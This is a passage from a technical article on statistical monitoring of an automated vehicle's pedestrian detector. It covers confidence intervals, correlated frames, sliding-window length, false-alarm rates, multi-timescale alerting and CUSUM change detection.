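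Engineers can define the window as the last 600 frames that contained a pedestrian, however old those frames are. Once filled, this window always holds 600 frames, but after a quiet night most of them may come from the previous afternoon, when the light was better. A window defined by time stays current, but the number of observations in it depends on the traffic. Engineers can combine the two by setting a maximum age and a minimum number of observations. If the window has too few observations, the indicator should return "no verdict" instead of a pass, and the safety case should specify how long the claim can stand without a verdict.

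An empty window can also be a sign that the detector is failing, because in service a detector that misses everyone produces the same record as an empty street. If a route normally yields eight pedestrians per window at that hour, and they arrive independently, the chance of meeting none is about 1 in 3,000. The real chance is higher because people often walk in groups, but an unexpectedly empty window still justifies a check against another sensor.

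### An interval for the miss rate

A window with few observations can give almost any rate by chance, so the indicator needs a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of observations. It works badly when misses are few. With no misses in 60 frames, it runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true miss rate could be above zero.

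The Wilson interval behaves better. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Suppose the invented detector misses 3 of 60 independent frames, a rate of 5%. The interval is centred on 7.7% with a half-width of 6.0 percentage points, so it runs from 1.7% to 13.7%. It includes both the healthy rate of 2% and the degraded rate of 6%, so this window does not show whether the detector is healthy or degraded. With no misses in 60 frames, the interval runs from 0% to 6.0%.

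The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of misses. For 3 misses out of 60, the lower limit is the miss rate at which three or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. This gives an interval from 1.0% to 13.9%. It is usually wider than the Wilson interval because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) uses it for small samples, where the textbook approximation fails.

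The formula used to calculate the upper confidence limit on the miss rate can change a safety argument. Salay and colleagues tested their detector on 67 frames from crowded scenes, and it missed 3 (4.5%). They used the textbook formula at 99% confidence and got an upper limit of 11.0%. The Wilson formula gives 16.0% for the same data. They then calculated the probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach. This is about 0.2% with the 11.0% limit and about 5% with the 16.0% limit.

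An interval also gives the indicator three possible results instead of two. An interval entirely above the threshold is strong evidence against the claim, one entirely below it supports the claim, and one that contains the threshold is inconclusive.

### Frames that fail together

These intervals assume that each frame is an independent trial, but neighbouring frames tend to be hits or misses together. The correlation ρ between neighbouring results measures this tendency. It is 0 if one result does not help predict the next, and 1 if the two are always the same.

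The simplest model assumes that the correlation falls by the same factor with each further frame, so that it is ρ for neighbours, ρ² for frames two apart and ρ³ for frames three apart. *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008) derives how many independent observations would give an equally precise average. This number is the effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

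At ρ = 0.9, 100 frames carry about as much information as five independent ones. If the miss rate is 2%, the frame after a miss is also a miss about 90% of the time, compared with only 0.2% for the frame after a hit, so an average run of misses lasts about ten frames, or one second. The approximation is accurate only for windows much longer than these runs. For ten frames it gives an effective sample size of 0.5, less than that of a single frame, while the full calculation gives 1.4.

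*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) replaces n in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size. If the invented detector misses 36 of 600 frames (6%) and the frames are independent, the interval runs from 4.4% to 8.2%, well above the claimed 2%. At ρ = 0.9, the 600 frames carry about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval runs from 1.6% to 19.9%. A detector that misses frames at three times the claimed rate for a minute can therefore still be one that meets the claim. Correlation also requires a longer window.

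Real correlations need not fall so steadily. Engineers can measure them at each distance k and use a more general formula, which *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) applies to simulations of fluid flow:

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2 × sum of (1 − k/n) × ρₖ)

Here ρₖ is the correlation between results k frames apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. Estimates of ρₖ from a short record are noisy, and any that are negative by chance would make the sample look more informative than it is. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) therefore counts negative values as zero, but describes the result as a rule of thumb, not a guaranteed lower limit.

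Correlation between frames reduces the effective sample size more when its cause lasts for the whole window. If haze on the lens gives every pair of frames a correlation of 0.05, however far apart they are, the effective sample size of n frames is n / (1 + 0.05(n − 1)). This is 19 for 600 frames and only 20 for 6,000. Engineers therefore learn almost nothing more about the detector's performance through other lenses by collecting more frames through the same hazy one.

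The effective sample size describes only the precision of an average. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that it does not give the probability of seeing no failures, which depends on how the failures cluster. In the running example (miss rate 2%, ρ = 0.9), a 600-frame window has no misses about 30% of the time. Treating the window as 32 independent frames would give 53%, and treating it as 600 independent frames would give about 1 in 200,000. A minute without misses is therefore weak evidence of a good detector, and engineers who use the wrong formula will misjudge the strength of that evidence.

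Correlation matters even more for sequences of misses. Salay and colleagues calculated the probability of 14 misses during an approach in uncrowded scenes. Assuming independent misses, they obtained about 1 in 87,000 from a frame miss rate of at most 6.7%. They acknowledge that the independence assumption does not hold for an unusual car, which the detector is likely to keep missing once it has missed it. In the extreme case, where the detector misses a car in every frame or in none, the probability of a hazardous sequence equals the frame miss rate of 6.7%, almost 6,000 times the probability calculated under independence.

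Engineers have several ways to deal with correlated frames:

- **Thinning** keeps only some of the frames. If the invented detector's engineers keep one frame a second, the correlation between neighbours falls from 0.9 to 0.35, and 60 frames remain with an effective sample size of about 29. Thinning makes simple formulas less misleading but adds no information, since the original 600 frames were worth about 32.
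- **Counting encounters** gives one result per pedestrian. Different pedestrians are much closer to independent than successive frames, although they may share the same rain or darkness. This changes the claim as well as the calculation, because a limit of 2% of frames is not a limit of 2% of people.
- **Block resampling**, or the block bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty from the data. A computer draws whole encounters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original window. It calculates the miss rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

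Suppose the 600 frames come from 12 encounters of 50 frames each. One pedestrian accounts for 30 of the 36 misses, and six others account for one each. In about 35% of the resampled windows, the pedestrian with 30 misses does not appear at all. In others she appears two or three times. The resulting interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 16%, because the measured miss rate of 6% depends almost entirely on one person. But resampling cannot correct for a sample that is too small. If none of the 12 encounters includes a miss, every resampled window will have a miss rate of zero. The blocks also have to be longer than the runs of misses, or resampling will split the runs and underestimate the uncertainty.

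### Changes in the mix of conditions

A pooled miss rate can change when the detector does not. Suppose that a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 6% in rain. If 10% of the pedestrians appear in rain, the pooled rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%

In a wet month, when half of them appear in rain, the pooled figure rises to 4.0%. An engineer who sees only that figure might spend days looking for a fault in the camera.

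The mix of conditions can also hide a real fault. Suppose the detector then gets worse in both conditions, with miss rates rising to 3% in clear weather and 8% in rain, while rain's share falls from 50% to 10%. The pooled rate still drops from 4.0% to 3.5%.

The usual remedy is to measure each condition separately and combine the results with fixed weights, such as the share of driving in rain that the safety case assumes. Engineers need this weighted rate to monitor the detector because, apart from chance variation, it changes only when performance within some condition changes. They also need the unadjusted rate to monitor the risk on the road, because if rain is more common than the safety case assumed, the vehicles miss more people even if the detector has not deteriorated.

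Salay and colleagues weight their results for crowded and uncrowded scenes by condition when they combine them. Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of their test data but contributed 89% of the calculated limit on hazardous sequences. The detector was not measurably worse in crowds, with a miss rate of 4.5% against 5.2% elsewhere. Crowded scenes contributed so much because their miss rate was estimated from just 67 frames, which left a wide margin of error. Collecting more crowded frames might therefore do more for the safety case than retraining the detector.

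### Separate counts for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this separation into a method for monitoring a component in service. They divide the operational design domain into situations, which are all the combinations of conditions such as weather and time of day. Three conditions with two values each give eight situations. For every situation, the method keeps a running count of successes and failures. It expresses the result in Subjective Logic, a form of probability calculus that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty as separate amounts. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate and the uncertainty are

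estimate = (r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

where a is the success rate that engineers assume before they have any data, usually 0.5.

A vehicle's sensors may not identify its situation with certainty. If they indicate an 80% chance of rain, CUBICS splits each result between the two conditions, so a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. This is simple but blurs the difference between situations. For example, if the true miss rates are 2% in dry weather and 6% in rain, with half the frames from each, and the vehicle always assigns 80% probability to the correct condition, the estimates would converge on 2.8% and 5.2%. More data would not remove this error.

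Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on a widely used object detector and the validation images of BDD100K, a large collection of labelled road scenes. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a pooled recall of 0.653. The results varied greatly between situations:

| Situation | People found | CUBICS estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 of 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
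| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure barely reflects the poor result in fog because fog at dawn or dusk accounts for fewer than one person in a thousand. It fairly describes clear days, despite the paper's statement that it represents neither good nor bad conditions. Herd and colleagues treat the result in fog mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use in fog. The Wilson interval for recall in fog (5 of 22) runs from 10% to 43%. Recall is therefore clearly lower than in daylight if the 22 results are independent, but they may not be, since people in the same image share the same fog.

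When CUBICS combines the situations into one overall estimate, it again gets 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled calculation. The extra uncertainty comes from the situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each occurs.

The sensitivity tests varied three things, including the assumed success rate. Raising this rate from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed the estimate for clear days but raised the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283. In a test of scarce data, the detector missed the only truck in the images of foggy nights, so its raw recall was zero. CUBICS gave an estimate of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667, which is correctly high because a single truck is very little evidence.

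The remaining test simulated a vehicle that mistakes clear days for fog or snowy nights by moving up to half of the evidence for clear days into one of those situations. The estimates for bad weather rose, especially in fog, where there was little genuine evidence to dilute the error. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases and conclude that such mistakes do not produce overconfident results, but their own formula implies the opposite. Moving 1% of the evidence from clear days into fog would raise the estimate from 0.25 to 0.51 and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. A small error in recognising the weather could therefore make a dangerous situation look safer and better tested.

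The main evidence that the method converges on correct rates is a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations. The software always had access to the true situation, so the simulation did not test how the method splits results between situations.

CUBICS also gives a result from years ago the same weight as one from today, unlike a sliding window. If recall on clear days fell to 0.30, the next 200 people would lower the estimate only from 0.650 to 0.634. Herd and colleagues acknowledge the equal weighting and suggest that future work add a way to discount old evidence.

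With a sliding window, each extra condition also leaves fewer frames for each situation. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, so a 600-frame window can't include them all. Engineers could keep a separate window for each situation, but the window for fog might then reach back to the previous winter and include results from an older version of the software. They could also merge similar situations or use a statistical model that shares data between them, but either approach could hide a weakness specific to one situation.

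### Monitoring on several time scales

A single window cannot suit both a sudden failure and a slow decline. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes running three kinds of monitor together. Present-time monitoring checks the current input or output. Near-past monitoring looks for patterns that take several observations to confirm, such as an output that starts to oscillate. Near-future monitoring extrapolates a trend to warn before the output crosses a limit. A separate offline analysis can check the stored data for slower drift. For the invented detector, these might be a check for dark images, a one-minute miss rate, a forecast of that rate, and a monthly review.

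The argument for looking beyond the current frame is that well-designed systems can tolerate one wrong output. A component that keeps failing is more dangerous because another part of the system may fail before that component recovers.

The published results cover only present-time monitoring. A network inspects photographs of welds on car axles at a Renault factory, and the monitors checked whether each image was too dark, too bright or blurred. An independent French laboratory tested the monitors on 11,000 images. They caught 90% to 100% of the seriously degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of their alarms were false. These results measure how well the monitors detected poor images, not wrong verdicts on welds, and they don't show whether combining time scales works better than using a single one.

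Forecasting from sliding windows can turn a brief run of misses into a false trend, because consecutive windows share almost all their frames. If the invented detector misses one pedestrian ten times in a row, the one-minute miss rate climbs by 1.7 percentage points in a second. A monitor that extrapolated this climb would predict a further rise of 17 points over the next ten seconds, even if the detector missed nobody else. Comparing non-overlapping windows avoids this problem, but the monitor then has to wait for several complete windows before it can make a forecast.

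## How long should the window be?

A shorter window reveals a change sooner, but random variation affects its results more. For the invented detector, whose miss rate rises from 2% to 6%, engineers can calculate both effects exactly.

### The trade-off in a single window

Suppose for now that the frames are independent and the windows do not overlap. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, which NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* also uses for defective items from a factory. With a miss rate of p, the chance of c or more misses in n frames is

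P(c or more) = sum from k = c to n of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of n. To find the alarm count, engineers set p to 2% and raise c until the sum falls below 0.1%. They then repeat the sum with the same c and p = 6%, which gives the chance that a window of degraded frames raises the alarm.

| Window | Duration | Alarm count | False-alarm chance per window | Chance of catching a rise to 6% | Average delay |
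|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frames | 5 s | 6 (12%) | 0.048% | 7.8% | 64 s |
| 100 frames | 10 s | 8 (8%) | 0.093% | 25% | 40 s |
| 500 frames | 50 s | 22 (4.4%) | 0.061% | 95% | 53 s |
| 2,000 frames | 200 s | 62 (3.1%) | 0.067% | over 99.99% | 200 s |

The average delay in detecting a rise in the miss rate is the window's duration divided by the chance that a single window detects the rise, assuming the rise begins at the start of a window. A 50-frame window lasts only 5 seconds, but it takes about 13 such windows on average to detect a tripling of the miss rate. The number of misses that triggers an alarm corresponds to a miss rate of 12%, twice the degraded rate, because a lower number would produce too many false alarms.

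The 500-frame window is faster than the 100-frame window when the two have similar hourly false-alarm rates. The 100-frame window is fastest in the table only because the table fixes the chance of a false alarm per window, and an hour contains five times as many 100-frame windows as 500-frame ones. The 100-frame window therefore gives 0.34 false alarms an hour, while the 500-frame window gives 0.04. Raising the 100-frame window's alarm count from eight to nine cuts its false alarms to 0.07 an hour, which is still more than the 500-frame window gives, and increases its average delay to 68 seconds.

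### The sample-size formula

Engineers can estimate the window length they need without trying each one. Let p0 be the healthy miss rate and p1 the degraded rate they want to catch. Then

n = [(z_α√(p0(1−p0)) + z_β√(p1(1−p1)))/(p1−p0)]²

Here z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution. For a false-alarm chance of 0.1%, z_α is 3.09, and for a 90% chance of detection, z_β is 1.28. The alarm threshold has to lie 3.09 standard deviations above the healthy rate and 1.28 below the degraded rate. The standard deviations shrink as the window grows, and the formula gives the window length at which these two distances add up to the gap between the two rates.

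The window has to be about 340 frames, or 34 seconds, to detect a rise from 2% to 6%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, which is a quarter as large, takes a window more than 12 times as long, about 4,240 frames or seven minutes.

The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one, which is inaccurate when misses are rare. An exact calculation shows that a 340-frame window with an alarm at 17 misses catches the rise only 81% of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required* recommends adding 1/(p1 − p0) to the result. In its example, detecting a rise in defective items from 10% to 20% takes 112 items instead of 102. For the invented detector, the correction adds 25 frames and gives 365, which is still too few. The shortest window that catches the rise at least 90% of the time has 410 frames and an alarm at 19 misses.

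Correlation changes these figures far more. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is about one nineteenth of the number of frames. The 340 frames become about 6,500, or 11 minutes of scored operation, and the 4,240 become about 80,600, or more than two hours. These figures are still too low, because misses that come in runs produce extreme counts more often than the effective sample size implies.

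Ignoring the correlation also causes far more false alarms than planned. Suppose engineers keep the 500-frame window and its alarm at 22 misses. A healthy detector has about one run of misses per window, and each run lasts ten frames on average, so two or three runs can raise the alarm. In a simple model where each frame depends only on the one before, the false-alarm chance rises from 0.06% to about 16% per window.

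### Overlapping windows and false alarms per hour

A sliding window moves forward one frame at a time, so at ten frames a second it produces 36,000 verdicts an hour. With a false-alarm chance of 0.061% per verdict, about 22 windows an hour would be over the alarm count. Neighbouring 500-frame windows share 499 frames, so if one is over the alarm count, the next probably is too, and an engineer would see fewer than 22 separate alarms.

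Statisticians study this problem using scan statistics. *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012) defines the scan statistic as the largest number of events in any window of a given length within a longer record. The indicator raises an alarm at some point in the record if this maximum reaches the alarm count.

Fang and Siegmund (2014), in *Poisson Approximation for Two Scan Statistics with Rates of Convergence*, explain why multiplying the number of windows by the chance per window can fail. Windows over the limit arrive in clumps, and the multiplication counts every window in a clump. Their approximation counts the clumps instead. For N independent frames, a window of n frames and an alarm count of c, the expected number of clumps is about

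(N − n + 1) × P(exactly c misses) × (c/n − p0)

The last factor accounts for the overlap between windows. In a published check with 7,680 trials, 30-trial windows and an event rate of 10%, the approximation gave a 2.96% chance of finding a window with 12 or more events, compared with an accurate value of 2.94%.

For the invented detector's 500-frame window, the formula gives 35,501 × 0.000356 × 0.024, or about 0.30 false alarms an hour, which is one every 3.3 hours. Each false alarm keeps the indicator over its limit for about 70 windows, or seven seconds in all. Separate 500-frame windows would give a false alarm only every 23 hours, because misses would have far fewer chances to bunch together inside one window. To bring the sliding window below that rate, engineers would have to raise its alarm count from 22 to 25, which gives one false alarm every 39 hours.

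The next table uses the alarm counts from the first one. An hour means an hour with a pedestrian in view.

| Window | False alarms per hour, separate windows | False alarms per hour, sliding window | 1,000 vehicles, sliding window | 1,000 vehicles with 20 such indicators each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 frames | 0.34 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 100 frames | 0.34 | 1.6 | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 500 frames | 0.044 | 0.30 | 300 | 6,100 |
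| 2,000 frames | 0.012 | 0.10 | 100 | 1,900 |

Even a 0.1% chance of a false alarm can produce thousands of alarms an hour, more than any team could investigate. The expected numbers of false alarms from each indicator add up even if the indicators are related. Related indicators only make the alarms more likely to arrive together.

Suppose each of the 1,000 vehicles has a pedestrian in view for an hour a day, and engineers can investigate about one false alarm a day from all 20 indicators. The alarm count for the 500-frame window then has to increase from 22 to 31. At a miss rate of 6%, a full window has only a 45% chance of reaching this count, down from 95%, although the window gets further chances as it slides. A 1,000-frame window with an alarm at 48 misses restores the chance to about 95% and still gives less than one false alarm a day. However, after the miss rate rises, the expected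 number of misses takes 70 seconds to reach the alarm count, instead of 30 seconds with the original settings.

Pooling the vehicles fills a window much faster. A thousand vehicles with a pedestrian in view produce 10,000 scored frames a second, and frames from different vehicles are much closer to independent than neighbouring frames from one camera. But pooling reveals only faults that many vehicles share. If one camera in the thousand misses every pedestrian, the pooled miss rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on monitoring web services, gives the same warning about combining several small services into one figure.

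Google also suggests artificial requests for services with little traffic, but notes that their successes can mask failures that affect only real users. For a camera, the equivalent would be feeding labelled test images into the network during quiet periods. These images would not pass through the hazy lens, so they would test only the network.

An average time between false alarms also says little about any particular trip. If the average is 3.3 hours, the chance of a false alarm in a given ten minutes is still about 5%. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, therefore limit the chance of a false alarm within any interval of a fixed length. Their formula guarantees that this chance is at most

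1 − (1 − chance per window)^(number of frames in the interval)

With the original settings, the formula gives a limit of 97% for ten minutes, far above the realistic 5%, because it treats overlapping windows as independent. To guarantee 5%, engineers would have to set the alarm at 27 misses, and a full window would then have a 74% chance of catching a rise to 6%, down from 95%. The guarantee is more useful when the window and the interval are short, as in the paper's examples, which use six samples in the window and 60 or 300 in the interval.

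All these calculations assume that frames are independent. *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013) extends scan statistics to correlated observations by using the covariance between them. Engineers can also replay long recordings from healthy vehicles and count the false alarms. This requires no model of the correlation, but the recordings must total many more hours than the intended time between false alarms.

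### Dilution and short faults

After the miss rate changes, a sliding window still contains frames from before the change. If m of its n frames date from after the change, its expected miss rate has moved m/n of the way from the old rate to the new one. Ten seconds after the rise from 2% to 6%, a 500-frame window contains 100 new frames, and its expected rate is 2.8%. The expected rate reaches the alarm threshold of 4.4% after 30 seconds. The 2,000-frame window has a lower threshold, 3.1%, but its expected rate takes 55 seconds to reach it.

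A fault that ends before the window fills may never trigger an alarm. If low sun raises the miss rate to 6% for ten seconds, the expected rate in the 500-frame window peaks at 2.8%, and the chance of being over the limit at that peak is about 3%. Even a complete failure can go undetected if it is short. If the detector misses everyone for one second, it adds ten misses to a window that would otherwise contain about ten, and the total reaches 22 only about 28% of the time. The 50-frame window would raise an alarm by the sixth missed frame.

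Statisticians call these temporary faults transient changes. In the usual theory of change detection, a change is assumed to be permanent, and the aim is to minimise the average delay before an alarm. A late alarm may be worthless for a temporary change, so researchers instead maximise the chance of an alarm within a set time.

Egea-Roca and colleagues take this approach to satellite navigation, where signals reflected from buildings can corrupt a position. Navigation standards specify a "time to alert", the longest permitted delay before a warning. They multiply it by the sampling rate to get the window length, so a time to alert of six seconds with one sample a second gives a window of six samples. They count any alarm raised after the time to alert as a missed detection, even if the fault is still present.

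Their test is a finite moving average. It scores each observation by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the fault to its probability in normal operation, and raises an alarm when the sum of the last n scores crosses a threshold. For the invented detector, a miss scores ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 and a hit scores ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.04. With a fixed number of frames, the sum rises and falls with the number of misses, so setting an alarm threshold on the plain miss rate over a sliding window is already a finite moving average test.

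In a million simulated runs, this test missed fewer faults than CUSUM (a running total of evidence with no fixed window) or a test on the latest sample alone, at the same false-alarm probability. But the simulated faults were exactly the size the tests were designed for, and the window matched the permitted delay. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the moving average seems sensitive to a difference between the window's length and the fault's duration. For the invented detector, nobody knows in advance how long the low sun will last.

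*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) measures a test by its chance of detecting the signal and its average delay when it does. Engineers need both numbers because a test that detects only the most obvious faults can have a short average delay.

The moving average also ignores the order of the misses. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) derives a test that takes the order into account. For each possible starting point of the change within the window, the test multiplies the evidence from that point onwards, then adds up the products. In the running example, each miss counts as a factor of 3 and each hit as 0.96. For three frames in the order hit, miss, miss, the three starting points give 8.6, 9 and 3, a total of 20.6. For miss, miss, hit, they give 8.6, 2.9 and 0.96, a total of 12.5. Both sequences contain two misses,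 but the first has a higher total because recent misses fit better with a change that has just begun.

Tajer and Heydari prove that this test gives the best average chance of an alarm within the permitted delay, provided that the frames are independent and both miss rates are known. The best threshold varies with the recent observations, which makes the test harder to explain in a safety case than a fixed count. A fixed threshold becomes nearly as good when the window is long compared with

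ln(average number of frames between false alarms) / average evidence per degraded frame

The average evidence is the mean score at the degraded rate, which is 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042, or about 0.027. If engineers accept one false alarm in 24 hours of scored frames, the logarithm is 13.7, and dividing it by the average evidence gives a window of about 510 frames, or 51 seconds. A rise to only 3% needs about 6,200 frames, or ten minutes. These lengths are a rough guide, because the proof concerns windows that grow without limit, but they confirm that a 50-frame window is much too short to detect a moderate rise.

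### The longest useful delay

So far, the window length has depended on statistics alone. The hazard sets a separate limit. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but usually rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. Detection and reaction both have to fit inside the interval, as *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) sets out:

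detection time + reaction time ≤ fault tolerant time interval

When the fault is a single missed pedestrian, the interval lasts a few seconds at most. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) describes a system running at ten frames a second that continuously fails to perceive an object. By the time a monitor detects the failure, the vehicle may be too close to avoid a collision even with full braking. The margin is larger if the driving policy calls for gentle braking. Salay and colleagues assume a policy under which the vehicle must detect a stopped car early enough to brake comfortably and stop 4 metres behind it, which leaves some room for harder braking if detection is late.

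No windowed error rate can meet this deadline. A 500-frame window needs 30 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. A runtime monitor or another sensor must protect that pedestrian. The indicator limits how long the vehicle keeps driving with a worse detector, so engineers can derive the indicator's deadline from the extra risk during that time.

Suppose that the invented detector causes one dangerous event per 100,000 hours of scored operation at a miss rate of 2%, and that the number of events is proportional to the miss rate. A miss rate of 6% then adds two events per 100,000 hours. If the safety case allows each degradation to add at most a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous event, the vehicle may operate in this state for 0.05 hours, or three minutes. If the vehicle needs 30 seconds of that time to reach a safe place, 150 seconds, or 1,500 frames,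 remain for detecting the degradation.

A 410-frame window easily meets the deadline if frames are independent, but a correlation of 0.9 raises the requirement to about 7,800 frames, or 13 minutes, which is too long. Egea-Roca and colleagues explain that navigation engineers in this situation first set the threshold to satisfy the limit on false alarms, then check the chance of a missed detection. If that chance is too high, they declare the monitor unavailable. A perception team could follow the same rule and leave such an indicator out of any claim about fast response. The team could also accept more false alarms, choose a more informative measurement than hits and misses, or show that another safeguard makes a longer delay tolerable.

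### Short and long windows together

Short windows catch brief failures and long windows catch modest but lasting ones, so engineers can run both and raise an alarm when either reaches its threshold. The false alarms add up, so each window needs a higher threshold than it would on its own. A short window that alarms at 8 misses in 50 frames gives one false alarm every 34 hours, and a long window that alarms at 66 misses in 2,000 frames gives one every 62 hours. Together they give about one every 22 hours, assuming independent frames. The short window catches every one-second blackout, and the long window's expected count reaches its threshold 65 seconds after the miss rate rises to 6%. Detecting a lasting rise to 3% would still require a third, longer window.

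Google's engineers use several window lengths for web services. They set a target, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days, and call the remaining 0.1% the "error budget". They alert someone immediately if the error rate over an hour is more than 14.4 times 0.1%, which uses up 2% of the month's budget. They use lower multiples for windows of six hours, one day and three days. If they raised an alert whenever the error rate over ten minutes reached 0.1%, they could get 144 alerts a day and still meet the monthly target.

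These default settings do not suit a pedestrian detector. A rise from 2% to 6% reaches only three times the permitted rate, which is exactly the threshold for Google's 24-hour window, so the vehicle could operate with the worse detector for a day without an alert. The method of setting each threshold by how much harm would accumulate before an alarm is more useful, and the three-minute deadline was calculated the same way.

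Another reason Google combines short and long windows is that the error rate in a long window stays over the threshold after a fault ends, because the window still contains the old errors. With a 36-hour window, a complete outage triggers an alert after about two minutes, but the alert continues for 36 hours. Google therefore requires the error rate to be over the threshold in both the long window and a short one, usually a twelfth as long. With a one-hour window and a five-minute window, the alert stops about five minutes after the errors end.

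A web service with thousands of requests a minute collects plenty of data even in the short window. Perception misses are much scarcer. If engineers pair a 600-frame window with a 50-frame one and set both thresholds at 4.2%, the alarm requires at least three misses in the short window. At a true miss rate of 6%, that window contains two or fewer 42% of the time, so the alarm would turn on and off during a real fault. A longer second window, or a lower threshold for it, would avoid this.

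### Requiring an alarm to persist

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait before sounding them. Hospitals have tried this with patient monitors, which often sound when a patient moves or a sensor slips. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that in one intensive care unit, a 14-second delay reduced false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay by 67%. In a record of 316,688 alarms from 6,701 trauma patients, a two-second delay would have removed 25% of alarms and a five-second delay 49%. The second result includes all alarms, so it doesn't show how many of the removed ones were false.

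Delaying the alarm works well on a patient monitor because a slipped sensor often recovers within seconds. It works less well on a sliding window, which already averages over time. False alarms from the 500-frame window last about seven seconds on average, so a one-second delay would remove few of them. Ten consecutive overlapping windows over the limit are also hardly stronger evidence than one.

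Requiring errors to persist before an alert fires can also hide an intermittent fault. Google gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alert that requires ten minutes of continuous errors never fires, because its timer resets each time the service recovers, even though each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget. A detector that fails whenever the vehicle drives between tall buildings could produce the same pattern.

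Engineers can avoid both problems by counting the windows over the limit without requiring them to be consecutive. Suppose the invented detector's alarm requires at least 18 misses in each of two of the last three separate 500-frame windows. A healthy detector reaches that count in 1.3% of windows, so any group of three raises a false alarm about 0.05% of the time, slightly less often than a single window with an alarm at 22. If the miss rate rises to 6%, the rule detects it within three windows over 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the single window. But the rule needs at least two windows, or 100 seconds. The hazard allowed 150 seconds for detection, so the third window would end exactly at the deadline, and if the rise began partway through a window, the alarm could come too late.

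## Do other change detectors give earlier warning?

The best length for a fixed window depends on the size of the next degradation, which engineers don't know. Several methods use the data to determine how far back to look. They do little better than a well-chosen window on the change that window was designed for, but some do much better on other changes.

### CUSUM, step by step

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from the 1950s. It scores each frame by its log-likelihood ratio, as the finite moving average does. For the invented detector, with a healthy miss rate of 2% and an assumed degraded rate of 6%, a miss scores +1.099 and a hit −0.042. The method adds each score to a running sum and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

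new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a set level. One miss outweighs 26 hits. A healthy detector averages 49 hits between misses, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 6% there are only about 16 hits between misses, and each miss leaves the sum about 0.45 higher than the last one did. A short trace shows both situations:

| Frames | Change in the sum | Sum afterwards |
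|---|---|---|
| 12 hits | −0.50, stopped at zero | 0 |
| 1 miss | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 hits | −1.25, stopped at zero | 0 |
| Miss rate rises to 6%, then 1 miss | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 14 hits | −0.58 | 0.52 |
| 1 miss | +1.10 | 1.61 |
| 9 hits | −0.38 | 1.24 |
| 1 miss | +1.10 | 2.34 |

Once the CUSUM sum resets to zero, earlier frames no longer count, so the reset in effect creates a window that starts when the evidence begins to build up.

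In 1971, Lorden judged detectors by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable observations. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reports that he showed CUSUM approaches the smallest possible worst-case delay as the average run length to false alarm grows without limit. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes as an improvement on Lorden's result. Both proofs assume that the frames are independent and that the healthy and degraded rates are known.

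Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the matching approximation for the delay:

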